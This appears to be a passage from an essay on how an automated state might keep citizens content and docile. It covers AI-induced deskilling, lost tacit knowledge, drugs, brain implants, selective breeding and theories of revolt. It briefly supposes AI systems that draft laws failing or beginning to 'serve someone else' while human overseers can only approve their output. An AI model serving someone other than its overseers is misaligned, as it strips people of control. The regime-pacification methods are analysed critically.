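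In both experiments, results varied with how people used AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Better learners may have chosen to ask for hints, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. Still, the result agrees with that of the Turkish trial, which assigned hints at random.

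People may not use AI in the way that teaches them most. Only 9% of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's study handed over the work entirely, but 61% of those in Liu and colleagues' study mostly asked for answers. The undergraduates in the first study knew that a test would follow and that their scores affected their pay, whereas the online participants in the second had no such reason to learn. Under managed contentment, most people would be like the online participants, since nobody would ever need them to work unaided.

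Outside classrooms, the findings are just as mixed. *The generative paradox* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. A randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm once the AI was gone, and less-educated adults kept part of what they had gained from it. The experiment tested people immediately, on the task they had just done, so it doesn't show that they learned a lasting skill.

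People may also fail to notice that they depend on AI. *The generative paradox* also describes two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants, in which AI improved people's accuracy but they substantially overestimated how well they had done. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more on a given task reported thinking less critically, and those who trusted their own ability more reported thinking more critically. These were self-reports, and people who misjudge their own performance may also misjudge how hard they think.

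### Doctors who lose their assistant

Experienced professionals have more skill to lose than students. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The software ran only on certain days, so the same doctors still examined some patients without it. The 19 doctors had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

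Doctors' detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The study also had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so another change over those six months could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired doctors may have missed more. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and they could presumably drop that habit faster than they could relearn a skill. Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating.

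A later trial in Norway, which shares one author with the Polish study, found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the software. Afterwards, allowing for differences between patients, they returned to roughly their earlier level.

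The two studies may be compatible. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they had little reason to rely on it. The Norwegian measure also left out growths smaller than five millimetres, and the Polish doctors may mostly have missed small ones. Beginners risk never acquiring the skill. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, though it included only six doctors.

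### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people the parts that designers can't work out how to automate. The operator's main remaining jobs are to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong. When it does go wrong, the situation is usually abnormal, so the operator needs more skill than before, after months or years of little practice.

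Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example. In June 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little or no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. They pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and never recovered. All 228 people on board died.

Bainbridge also noticed that, for a generation, an automated plant can look safer than it is because its first supervisors still have the knowledge they gained from running it by hand. Their successors learned only to supervise. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training. Organisations that automate to save money have a strong incentive to avoid that spending.

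The same problem could arise in government. In the imagined country where AI systems draft the laws, suppose a finance minister approves a machine-made budget every year for twenty years. If the systems then fail, or begin to serve someone else, she has to write her first budget during a crisis. Her predecessor might have managed, because he learned the work before the machines took it over. A country could keep human oversight in law for decades after its overseers had lost the ability to do anything but approve what the systems produce.

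### What written records leave out

Much of what skilled people know is tacit knowledge, which written instructions don't capture and which people pass on through practice and contact. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether nuclear weapons could disappear if such knowledge were lost. In interviews, American weapons designers told them that calculations and computer programs left out a great deal, and that newcomers needed years beside experienced colleagues to learn which simplifications they could trust. The sociologists also found that the Soviet Union and Britain needed years of their own trial and error to build the bomb, even though Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American design and British scientists had worked on the American project.

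MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if all design and testing stopped until the last designers had died, the world would in a sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. Later builders would have to reinvent them rather than just follow the documents. But they didn't claim that reinvention would be impossible. People would still know that such a weapon can work, and better computers and machine tools might make the job easier than it was in the 1940s.

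The United States later had this trouble with Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s. Few records of the process survived, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant, but their first batches didn't work properly. They eventually found that the old process had relied on an impurity in the raw material, which modern cleaning removed. The original makers hadn't known this, so they couldn't have written it down. The new team succeeded after years of delay, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

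A craft can also decline while people still practise it, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In a 2004 paper, he supposed that each new generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky or are unusually talented and surpass it. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. In his model, average skill changes in each generation by

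−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of 1,000 learners gains about 0.49 points of skill per generation, while a group of 300 loses about 0.72. The two effects balance at about 620 learners.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Its people made bone tools and ate fish for thousands of years, then stopped doing both. Europeans later recorded a much simpler set of tools there than on the mainland. Henrich argued that the population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

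Other researchers dispute this. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that Aboriginal Tasmanians had the tools their way of life required, since foragers tend to make complicated equipment where finding food is risky. Others have suggested that seals and shellfish gave more food for less work than fish did. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists argued that the evidence didn't support population size as a general explanation for changes in technology. They also questioned the model's assumption that people find and copy the best practitioner. If the critics are right, Tasmanians gave up fishing because they had better uses for their time, and we can learn little about involuntary loss from their case.

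The model may still be useful for thinking about automation, because N is the number of learners, not inhabitants. If only 300 people in a country of 50 million learned to audit public accounts by hand, the country would be a very small society for that skill. The small number wouldn't matter much if auditors could learn from good textbooks and colleagues abroad, which the islanders didn't have.

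### When people stop training because they expect machines

People may stop learning a skill before a machine can replace it, because they decide whether to train based on the jobs they expect to exist. Suppose that becoming a public auditor costs $100,000 in fees and lost wages, and adds $250,000 to lifetime earnings if cities still employ human auditors. Training pays, on average, only if the chance that the jobs will survive is above 40%. If students put that chance at 50%, enough of them enrol, and when today's auditors retire the city can choose between people and software. If students put it at 30%, nobody enrols. The city then has to buy the software even if it is poor, and the next group of students takes this as evidence that the jobs were never going to survive.

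Liu and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen within one person. Each time someone hands over a task and gets an instant answer, doing the next one unaided feels slower, so they become more likely to hand that over too. Liu and colleagues compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people's satisfaction returns to its earlier level after their circumstances change. Their experiments were too short to test the idea.

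People sometimes keep training for work that software is expected to take over. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would do better within five years. Medical schools and hospitals kept training them, and nearly a decade later the United States still had too few. If they had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would now depend on software whether or not it was good enough. Hospitals ignored him partly because they needed radiologists in the meantime and could be sued for missed cancers. A state whose citizens are content is under no similar pressure to keep training people who could replace its systems.

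### Forgetting how to govern

To run a country, officials need to know how to draw up budgets and check that contractors have done the work, and citizens need to know how to hold a meeting, settle a quarrel within a group and recognise a leader who is lying to them. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into writing. Tocqueville expected people to lose such abilities if they handed over their minor affairs, but nobody has tested this in a modern country.

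The Belgian Congo is a fairly close historical parallel. After the Second World War, the colonial government built clinics and primary schools on a large scale, while keeping Congolese people out of nearly all senior posts in the administration and the army. It saw itself as a father raising children. When the colony became independent in June 1960, fewer than 30 Congolese had university degrees. The army mutinied within a week, most of the Belgian officials fled, and the new government had almost nobody with experience running a ministry.

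Inexperience was only one cause of the collapse. Belgium also sent troops and supported a breakaway province rich in copper. Congolese people still knew how to govern themselves in general, having run villages and, in earlier centuries, kingdoms. But the colonial government had never let them gain experience with the particular institutions and systems on which the country now depended. Citizens of an automated state might similarly be able to organise a football league but not run an electricity grid.

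Eastern Europe is a milder example. The political scientist Marc Morjé Howard found in 2003 that people in formerly communist countries belonged to far fewer voluntary organisations than people in older democracies or in countries that had emerged from other kinds of dictatorship. He attributed this mainly to distrust rather than lost skills. Communist governments had pushed people into official organisations, so many came to distrust all organisations and relied on friends instead. Distrust may be harder to repair than a lack of skill, because a person can learn to run a committee in a few months, but only if she is willing to join one.

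### Skills that nobody misses

Most lost skills don't matter. Few people today can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. When a tool takes over a task, people often put the effort into something more useful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called this skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to the Polish study. Doctors who let software spot polyps might pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues think reallocation becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

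People have also recovered many skills after losing them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars once satellites made it seem unnecessary, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. Plenty of books and a few experienced navigators remained. Archaeologists have relearned how to make stone tools without teachers or texts, by breaking stones until the results matched the ancient ones. Given enough time, people can recover almost any technique if they know that it once worked. But the engineers who remade Fogbank had money, time and a government that wanted them to succeed, and a population trying to take power back from its rulers might have none of these.

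AI can also give people abilities they never had. Someone who left school at 16 can now ask AI to explain a city budget, a planning law or a court judgment that they would once have needed a lawyer to understand. *The generative paradox* describes a carefully designed AI tutor that produced substantial learning gains in undergraduate physics, and a similar tutor could presumably teach accounting or constitutional law. On this view, citizens with AI would be better prepared to govern themselves than any earlier population, even if they could do less without it.

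That holds as long as people can choose between competing AI systems and check one against another. If the tutor, the archive and the system that writes the budget all belong to the same ruler, people who want to replace the ruler would have to learn how from a teacher the ruler controls. Old paper textbooks, which could last for centuries, would help. Elderly officials who remembered doing the work themselves would also help, but they would be dead within about fifty years.

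## Drugs, brain stimulation and genetic selection

A ruler who doubts that comfort, entertainment or schooling will keep people quiet might try to act on their brains directly. To be useful to such a ruler, a drug, an implant or a breeding programme would have to make people satisfied, keep them satisfied for years, and leave them less inclined to challenge the government. Huxley's fictional drug soma has all three properties, but real methods usually have one or two.

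### Why satisfaction drifts back

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of satisfaction to drift back towards its earlier level. The idea became famous in 1978, when the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than people who had won nothing. But their study compared different people at a single moment. Panel surveys give better evidence because they question the same people year after year.

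In Germany's main panel survey, people who married became a little more satisfied around the time of the wedding and on average returned to their earlier level within a few years. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover. People who lost their jobs did not fully recover even after finding new ones, and people who became severely disabled recovered little. Another analysis of the panel found that about two-thirds of the effect of a higher income on happiness was gone after four years, while the effect of a more prestigious job did not fade.

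If people get used to extra money but not to higher status, a ruler who buys satisfaction with cash has to keep raising the payments. East Germany's leaders had a similar problem with cheap food. A ruler can't raise everyone's status at once, although a virtual world could let each player outrank thousands of computer-generated rivals.

Adaptation to wealth isn't always complete, though. Three economists surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives. The effect showed no sign of fading, but the prizes had a smaller effect on how happy the winners felt. Adaptation can also help a ruler. If people get used to losing a husband or wife, they may also get used to losing their say in government, but nobody has measured how long that takes.

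### Tolerance

Drugs raise mood faster than money does, but the effect usually wears off faster too. Someone who takes the same dose of heroin every day feels less from it over time and feels ill without it. In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain counters each change in mood with an opposing response, which grows with repetition and outlasts the drug. Suppose a first dose lifts mood by 5 points, and the opposing response eventually reaches 4. A regular user is then only 1 point above normal on the drug and 4 points below normal after it wears off.

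A drug like heroin does little to keep people content, but it lets a ruler threaten to cut off the supply of anyone who defies him. Raising the dose restores some of the pleasure at a growing risk of death, because users become tolerant to heroin's pleasure sooner than to its effect on breathing. Swiss clinics have supplied heroin to long-term addicts under supervision since the 1990s, and many patients have stayed on steady doses for years, with better health and less crime. For many of them, the main benefit is that they no longer have to look for the drug.

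### Wanting without liking

Electrical stimulation once seemed to offer pleasure that would not wear off. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, let rats press a lever that sent a current into their brains. With the electrode in certain places, rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour. In a later experiment, rats that could reach food for only a short time each day spent that time pressing the lever, and some starved.

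The psychiatrist Robert Heath began putting electrodes into patients' brains at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1950. In the early 1970s one patient, a young gay man whom Heath was trying to make heterosexual, pressed the button that stimulated his brain up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away.

The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge gave reasons to doubt that the rats and the patient were enjoying themselves, as most people had assumed. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a food without measuring how hard it works for it. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped eating and would have starved, but they still licked their lips at sugar.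 When he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated a part of the brain that made rats eat greedily, the animals showed no more liking for the food, and if anything more disgust.

Berridge concluded that wanting a reward and liking it are separable processes. Dopamine mainly drives wanting. Liking depends on much smaller brain areas that respond to the brain's own opioids and similar chemicals, and it is harder to increase. Addicts often report craving a drug more as they enjoy it less. Some people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that imitate dopamine start gambling or shopping compulsively, and stop when the dose comes down. Berridge and a colleague later noted that Heath's reports contain little sign that his patient found the stimulation itself pleasant.

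A system that drives wanting, such as a slot machine or an endless feed of videos, can take up people's days without making them content. That might be enough for a ruler who only needs them busy. But people who always want more and never feel satisfied could also be irritable, and they might not stay quiet if the system failed.

### Delgado's civilised society

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale University, was the scientist most willing to propose brain electrodes as a social remedy. In 1963 he stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to an electrode in its brain. In *Physical Control of the Mind: Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969), he urged governments to make understanding and influencing the mind a national goal on the scale of the space programme, so that people could become happier and less cruel.

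Delgado did not think a dictator could rule people by transmitter, because stimulation could start or stop behaviour the brain already produced but couldn't implant ideas. In one of his experiments, stimulation even helped a weaker animal control a stronger one. He wired an aggressive male monkey, the boss of its colony, so that pressing a lever in the cage calmed it. A female low in the hierarchy learned to press the lever whenever the boss threatened her.

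Newspapers covered the bull experiment enthusiastically, but many readers found the book alarming. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin campaigned against brain surgery as a means of social control, and Valenstein argued that the current had probably made the bull turn aside without removing its aggression. Delgado moved to Madrid in 1974, and work of this kind lost much of its support.

### Electrodes for depression

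Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send a steady current to part of the brain, became a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease. In 2005 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published results from six people with severe depression that no other treatment had helped. Most of them improved. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, the first patient felt a sudden calm on the operating table, which she compared to noticing the first shoots of spring. The calm vanished when the team switched the current off. The lasting improvement came over months and involved no euphoria. Mayberg says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0", and the rest is up to them.

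Larger trials were disappointing. One, paid for by the manufacturer St. Jude Medical, compared patients whose implants were on with patients whose implants were off. Healthcare Brew (2024) reports that the two groups' symptoms did not differ significantly after six months and the company stopped enrolling patients early. A second American trial, with electrodes in another area of the brain, also failed. A Dutch trial succeeded in 2016, after doctors had spent months adjusting each patient's settings. Ten of 25 patients responded, and those who took part in a later blinded comparison were much worse with the current off.

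Deep brain stimulation for depression remains experimental. In *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (July 2025), Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg called it effective and safe but acknowledged that no regulator had approved it. They cited a pooled analysis in which half of 275 patients responded in the long term. All three have financial ties to companies that make such devices. In *Has Deep Brain Stimulation Shown Its Full Potential in Treatment-Resistant Depression?* (2025), Puke, Rosselet Amoussou and colleagues reported that up to 90% of patients benefited in some studies where everyone knew the current was on, but randomised trials gave less consistent results.

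TRANSCEND, an American trial, may settle part of the question. It compares a year of deep brain stimulation with a year of sham stimulation, because earlier trials may have stopped too soon. Emory, one of its 25 sites, treated its first patient in July 2025 (Emory University, 2025). CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)* listed the trial as still recruiting in June 2026.

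When stimulation works, the benefit seems to last much longer than a drug's. Fenoy, Schulz and colleagues, in *Deep brain stimulation of the “medial forebrain bundle”*, followed ten patients and found that the effect lasted up to five years. But relief from illness differs from added pleasure. In Shanghai, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for brain signals that predict which patients will improve. They chose 26 severely depressed patients from 524 candidates and stimulated an area that overlaps the nucleus accumbens, a centre of the reward system. At a stage when everyone knew the current was on, half of the patients responded and anxiety fell. Scores for enjoyment and interest also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

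### The patient who asked for more

Stimulation can produce intense happiness in some people. In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik, with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discussed a 33-year-old German who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While resetting his stimulator, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings out of 10. According to Nautilus, the man rated his happiness 2 and his anxiety 8 at one volt. At four volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

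They settled on three volts, which made him feel roughly normal. The next day he said he felt fine but asked to be a little happier for the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that a person needs room for moods to rise and fall. The man later stopped coming to his check-ups. Synofzik and his colleagues did not think it wrong in itself to make someone happier this way, but they saw no evidence that it would benefit the person enough to justify the cost and risk.

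*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) describes a Dutch woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt very happy at one setting of her brain implant, although her symptoms had not improved. She begged her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, not to change it, but he switched the device off because his job was to treat her disorder. Schermer questions how far a request made under the influence of the stimulation counts as the patient's own. The same doubt would apply to a population that voted to keep its implants on.

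Neither patient was passive. The man asked for a higher voltage, and the woman asked her psychiatrist to leave the setting as it was. Somebody else's control of the settings kept them in check. The same would be true of a ruler's subjects, and the ruler could punish them by turning the voltage down as well as please them. Stimulation that people control themselves can have more extreme effects. In a case published in 1986, a woman with an electrode for chronic pain found that the current gave her an erotic feeling, and pressed her button for whole days. She neglected her family and hygiene for two years and wore an open sore into her finger, so she would have posed no threat to a government but would also have been of no use to one that needed workers.

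Brain implants are currently too expensive for mass use. The figures in the Nautilus extract come to at least $70,000 per patient, so implants for 10 million adults would cost at least $700 billion, not counting new batteries every few years. Robotic surgeons could lower the price, but a regime would still have to persuade or force people to have brain surgery.

### Does a better mood make people harder to rule?

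David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering by biological means, thinks that making people happy would be a poor way to control them. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he argues that low mood evolved partly as a way of submitting to stronger rivals, so raising everyone's mood would undermine authority. In *Totalitarian*, a section of his critique of *Brave New World*, he cites evidence from SSRIs, antidepressants that increase the action of the brain chemical serotonin. Rats and monkeys given these drugs rise in rank or stop submitting to others. Pearce admits that this "isn't decisive", because people differ from rats.

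In the best-known experiment, in 1991, Michael Raleigh and his colleagues removed the dominant male from each of 12 groups of vervet monkeys and gave one of the two remaining males a drug that either raised or lowered his serotonin activity. The treated male became dominant every time the drug raised it, and the other male became dominant when the drug lowered it. But the same team had found earlier that a male's serotonin rose after he gained rank and fell after he lost it, so low status may cause low mood as well as the reverse.

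Evidence from people is thinner and mixed. In a small British trial, healthy volunteers on the SSRI citalopram seemed less submissive to their flatmates. In another trial, a single dose of the same drug made people less likely to reject an unfair offer of money, apparently because they became more reluctant to harm the person who made it. Only the first result fits Pearce's prediction.

SSRIs can also dull feeling. In a survey of 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, 46% said their emotions had become blunted. Depression itself causes some of this, but healthy volunteers who took an SSRI for about three weeks also responded less to rewards in a learning task. Blunted people are not especially happy, but they may be less troubled by things that would otherwise make them angry, which might suit a ruler better than euphoria. The effect of these drugs can last for years. In a British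 trial of long-term users who felt well enough to consider stopping, 56% of those who switched to a placebo relapsed within a year, compared with 39% of those who continued.

More than one in ten American adults take antidepressants, and American politics has not become noticeably docile. That isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that any political effect is small. Pearce's argument is about the kind of happiness that gives people energy, but a ruler could choose a different drug. Antipsychotics, for example, can make people passive without making them content. Soviet psychiatrists gave some dissidents large doses, which left them slow and miserable.

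### States that sold drink

Governments have often supplied their subjects with intoxicating drugs, though usually to raise money. In nineteenth-century Russia, taxes on vodka brought in about a third of the state's revenue. In 1858 and 1859, peasants in many provinces swore off vodka to protest its price and quality, and officials treated their sobriety as a threat to the treasury. Crowds wrecked taverns, and the government sent troops.

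Nicholas II banned vodka when war began in 1914, and the state lost a large part of its revenue. He lost power in 1917, but military defeat and hunger explain that better than the population's sobriety does. Stalin brought back the state monopoly in the 1920s and later ordered more production to help pay for the army. When Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol sales in 1985, men's life expectancy rose by about three years. But the budget lost billions of roubles, people distilled their own alcohol, and public resentment helped to end the policy within a few years.

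Drink probably made it harder for some Russians to organise, and it gave them some relief from hard lives, but it did not reliably keep them quiet. Drunken reservists rioted during mobilisation in 1904 and 1914. Using drink to pacify people also damages the health of workers and soldiers, which would matter less to a government that did not need them.

South Africa's white authorities came closer to using drink deliberately. From 1908 Durban gave itself a monopoly on selling beer to Black residents and used the profits to pay for the administration that controlled them. Other towns copied the system. During the Soweto uprising of 1976, students burned beer halls and bottle stores because they thought the government was using alcohol to keep their parents submissive.

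### Breeding a docile population

Genetic selection would be attractive to a ruler who wants permanence because, unlike drugs and electrodes, it would not need constant supply. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) describes how a regime might use it. Because political outlook is partly heritable, a cautious regime could test citizens' genes and keep those inclined to critical thought out of the ruling party. A more ruthless one could sterilise or kill them, or require selective abortion. The most advanced could breed children in laboratories and raise them in state orphanages. Caplan thinks hidden sceptics would soon have almost no chance of reaching the top.

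Caplan starts with the party because he believes that succession usually ends totalitarian rule. A docile public would obey any leader, including a reformer, so the choice of leader matters most. He doesn't object to the technology itself. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, published in Bet On It, he argues that parents who chose their children's genes would want different things and produce a varied population, while a government could produce one "docile and conformist enough to make totalitarianism stable". Klein, in *Apprehensions over Designer Babies*, doubts that parental choice would stay separate from government control. He reasons that governments took an interest in schooling and would do the same with the design of babies, which would give the party in power a new way to reproduce itself.

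Genetic research on personality supports Caplan's premise better than his timetable. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 40% of the differences in personality between people in the same society, and a similar share of differences in general political outlook. But thousands of genetic variants contribute, each with a tiny effect, and researchers have identified few of them. Scores that add up the known variants predict only a few per cent of the differences in most personality traits.

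Suppose a genetic score predicts 4% of the differences in scepticism towards authority, and a regime bars the highest-scoring half of applicants. It would still admit about 36% of the most sceptical tenth, compared with 50% if it drew lots. Even a score that predicted the full 40% of the differences would admit about 9% of them. Watching how people behave would probably work better, and regimes already do that.

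Selection among embryos is also slow. If parents produce ten embryos and the state picks the one with the best score, the expected gain, in standard deviations of the trait, is about

1.54 × √(R / 2)

R is the share of differences between people that the score predicts, and 1.54 is how many standard deviations the best of ten random draws lies above the average. The division by 2 is there because siblings differ less than strangers. With R at 0.04, the gain is about 0.22 standard deviations, which would make the average child more docile than about 59% of the previous generation. If the scores stayed accurate, ten generations of selection, or at least 250 years, would make the average person more docile than about 98% of the original population.

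Selective breeding can change an animal's temperament within decades. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, keeping only the tamest in each generation. By the tenth generation 18% of the cubs eagerly sought human contact, and after more than thirty generations about three-quarters did. Applying this to people would be harder. Belyaev could observe tameness directly, choose very few parents and get a new generation every year. Tameness is also different from obedience, and nobody knows which human traits would keep a person loyal to a government. Agreeable people may follow orders or side with their neighbours against the police. A trait that goes with scepticism in a democracy could have a different effect under a dictatorship.

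A regime that selected against critical thinking might also breed out some of the curiosity it needed in engineers and generals. Rival states would quickly exploit that, but a regime with no rivals, and with machines to do its research, could do without that curiosity. It would also have the centuries the method requires. If the selection succeeded, people could not undo the change just by removing the ruler, because their children would inherit it.

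## Why comfortable people still revolt

No ruler has been able to fit a whole population with implants or breed it for obedience over centuries, so every population in the historical record was still capable of ordinary discontent. Several turned against their governments while fairly well housed, fed and entertained. Scholars disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for whether a ruler could keep a well-supplied population quiet permanently.

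### Four theories of discontent

Tocqueville thought the French revolted in 1789 partly because their lives had been getting better. *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789* describes the reign of Louis XVI as the old monarchy's most prosperous period. By one English traveller's estimate, maritime trade had doubled in twenty years. Officials had become gentler in collecting taxes and the king spent more on the poor, but public anger grew. The Revolution was centred on the area around Paris, where peasants no longer owed forced labour and officials assessed the main tax openly in front of the village. People fought hardest against it in Poitou, Brittany and the country near the mouth of the Loire, where the old institutions had changed least.

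One reason, he argued, is that people put up with evils that seem inevitable but find them intolerable once they see a way out, so a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform. His other reason applies more closely to managed contentment. The French state had become the country's largest customer, and far more families had come to live on its contracts, wages and interest payments. By 1789 it owed nearly 600 million francs. People had long endured bad public finances, but now these families were hurt directly. Merchants and investors, usually the class most friendly to any government, demanded reform most eagerly. People who received everything from the state would also be hurt directly by its mistakes.

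The regional comparison is weaker than it looks. Paris was also the capital, with more printers, clubs and politicians than anywhere else, and the west rebelled in 1793 largely because of conscription and the new government's treatment of the Church.

In 1962 the American political scientist James Davies proposed that revolutions come when a long rise in prosperity ends in a short, sharp fall while expectations keep rising. The theory became known as the J-curve because a graph of incomes looks like an upside-down J. Ted Gurr generalised it in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) as relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. The gap can open because people's prospects worsen, their expectations rise, or both, as in Davies's version.

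Ronald Inglehart, another American political scientist, thought that people who grow up secure take security for granted and care more about expressing themselves and having a say. In the early 1970s he asked people in six West European countries to pick the two most important of four goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, protecting free speech, and giving people more say in government decisions. Among the oldest, those who chose order and prices outnumbered those who chose free speech and more say by more than ten to one, while among the youngest the two groups were about equal.

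Suppose the imagined country raises its monthly payment by 3% a year for forty years, then freezes it. Davies would expect unrest soon afterwards. Gurr would too, unless the government had first persuaded people to expect less. He would also expect unrest without a freeze if people started comparing themselves with others who had more. Tocqueville would worry more about a government that began to return some decisions to the public. Inglehart would think the payment mattered less to each generation, and would look for unrest among the grandchildren of the first recipients.

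A careful ruler could stay safe under the first three theories by keeping supply steady and expectations low, and by never starting to reform. If Inglehart is right, that wouldn't work, because comfort slowly produces the demand for power. But people can express themselves in many ways without threatening a ruler's power, such as choosing their own clothes, music and partners. A government that allowed all of these might satisfy much of the demand.

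### What the growth figures show

Gurr and others tested these ideas on data from about 1948 to 1968. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Why Men Rebel?* (2016), the rich countries were very stable and the very poor ones less so. The least stable countries were in between. They tended to stay calm while their economies grew, but became unstable when growth stopped.

*Income Growth and Revolutions* (Knutsen, 2014) covers a much larger set of 150 countries between 1919 and 2003. Low short-term growth made both attempted and successful revolutions more likely. Revolutions also happened more often after J-curves, but Knutsen attributes this largely to the economic crisis at the end of the curve rather than the long rise before it. Higher income may have reduced the number of attempts, but that result was fragile and may have been due to oil. Higher income had no overall effect on how often revolutions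 succeeded.

If long prosperity doesn't by itself make a crisis more likely to cause a revolt, a ruler is safer than Davies's theory suggests. Forty years of generosity would add no special danger, and the ruler would mainly have to avoid sudden interruptions to it. An automated economy might have fewer recessions, but one bad failure could cut off everyone's supplies at once.

Hardship is also a poor predictor of when people act. Tilly points out in *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* that the first of the 1848 revolutions broke out in Sicily, a poor island far from Europe's new factories. In a study of France from 1830 to 1960, Tilly and David Snyder found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence. A nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary journal had already observed that "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry."

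### Ten people and one change of mind

Timur Kuran explained why discontent and revolt so often come apart. In Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper that appeared months before the Berlin Wall fell, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of pretending. Let x be someone's private preference, running from 0 for the existing government to 1 for the opposition, and let S be the share of the public they expect to side with the opposition. They come out against the government when

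F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the benefit of openly backing the opposition, and f is the benefit of openly backing the government. Each includes things like friends, safety and a good job, and is larger when that side is larger. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when what people say matches what they think. The formula leaves out the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's choice hardly affects who wins. As S rises, joining becomes more attractive, so each person has a tipping point. In work on riots, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had called this a threshold, the proportion of a group that someone would have to see join before joining too.

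Suppose ten neighbours would each protest in the town square if they saw enough others there first. The numbers they need to see are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person goes out alone, but nobody follows because everyone else needs to see at least two people, so she goes home. The tenth will never join, since there are only nine others.

Now suppose the second neighbour's threshold falls from 2 to 1, perhaps because the police have beaten her brother. She joins the first neighbour in the square. The third sees two people and comes out, the fourth sees three, and soon nine of the ten are there. The average threshold falls only from 4.7 to 4.6, so a poll on people's willingness to protest would show almost no change.

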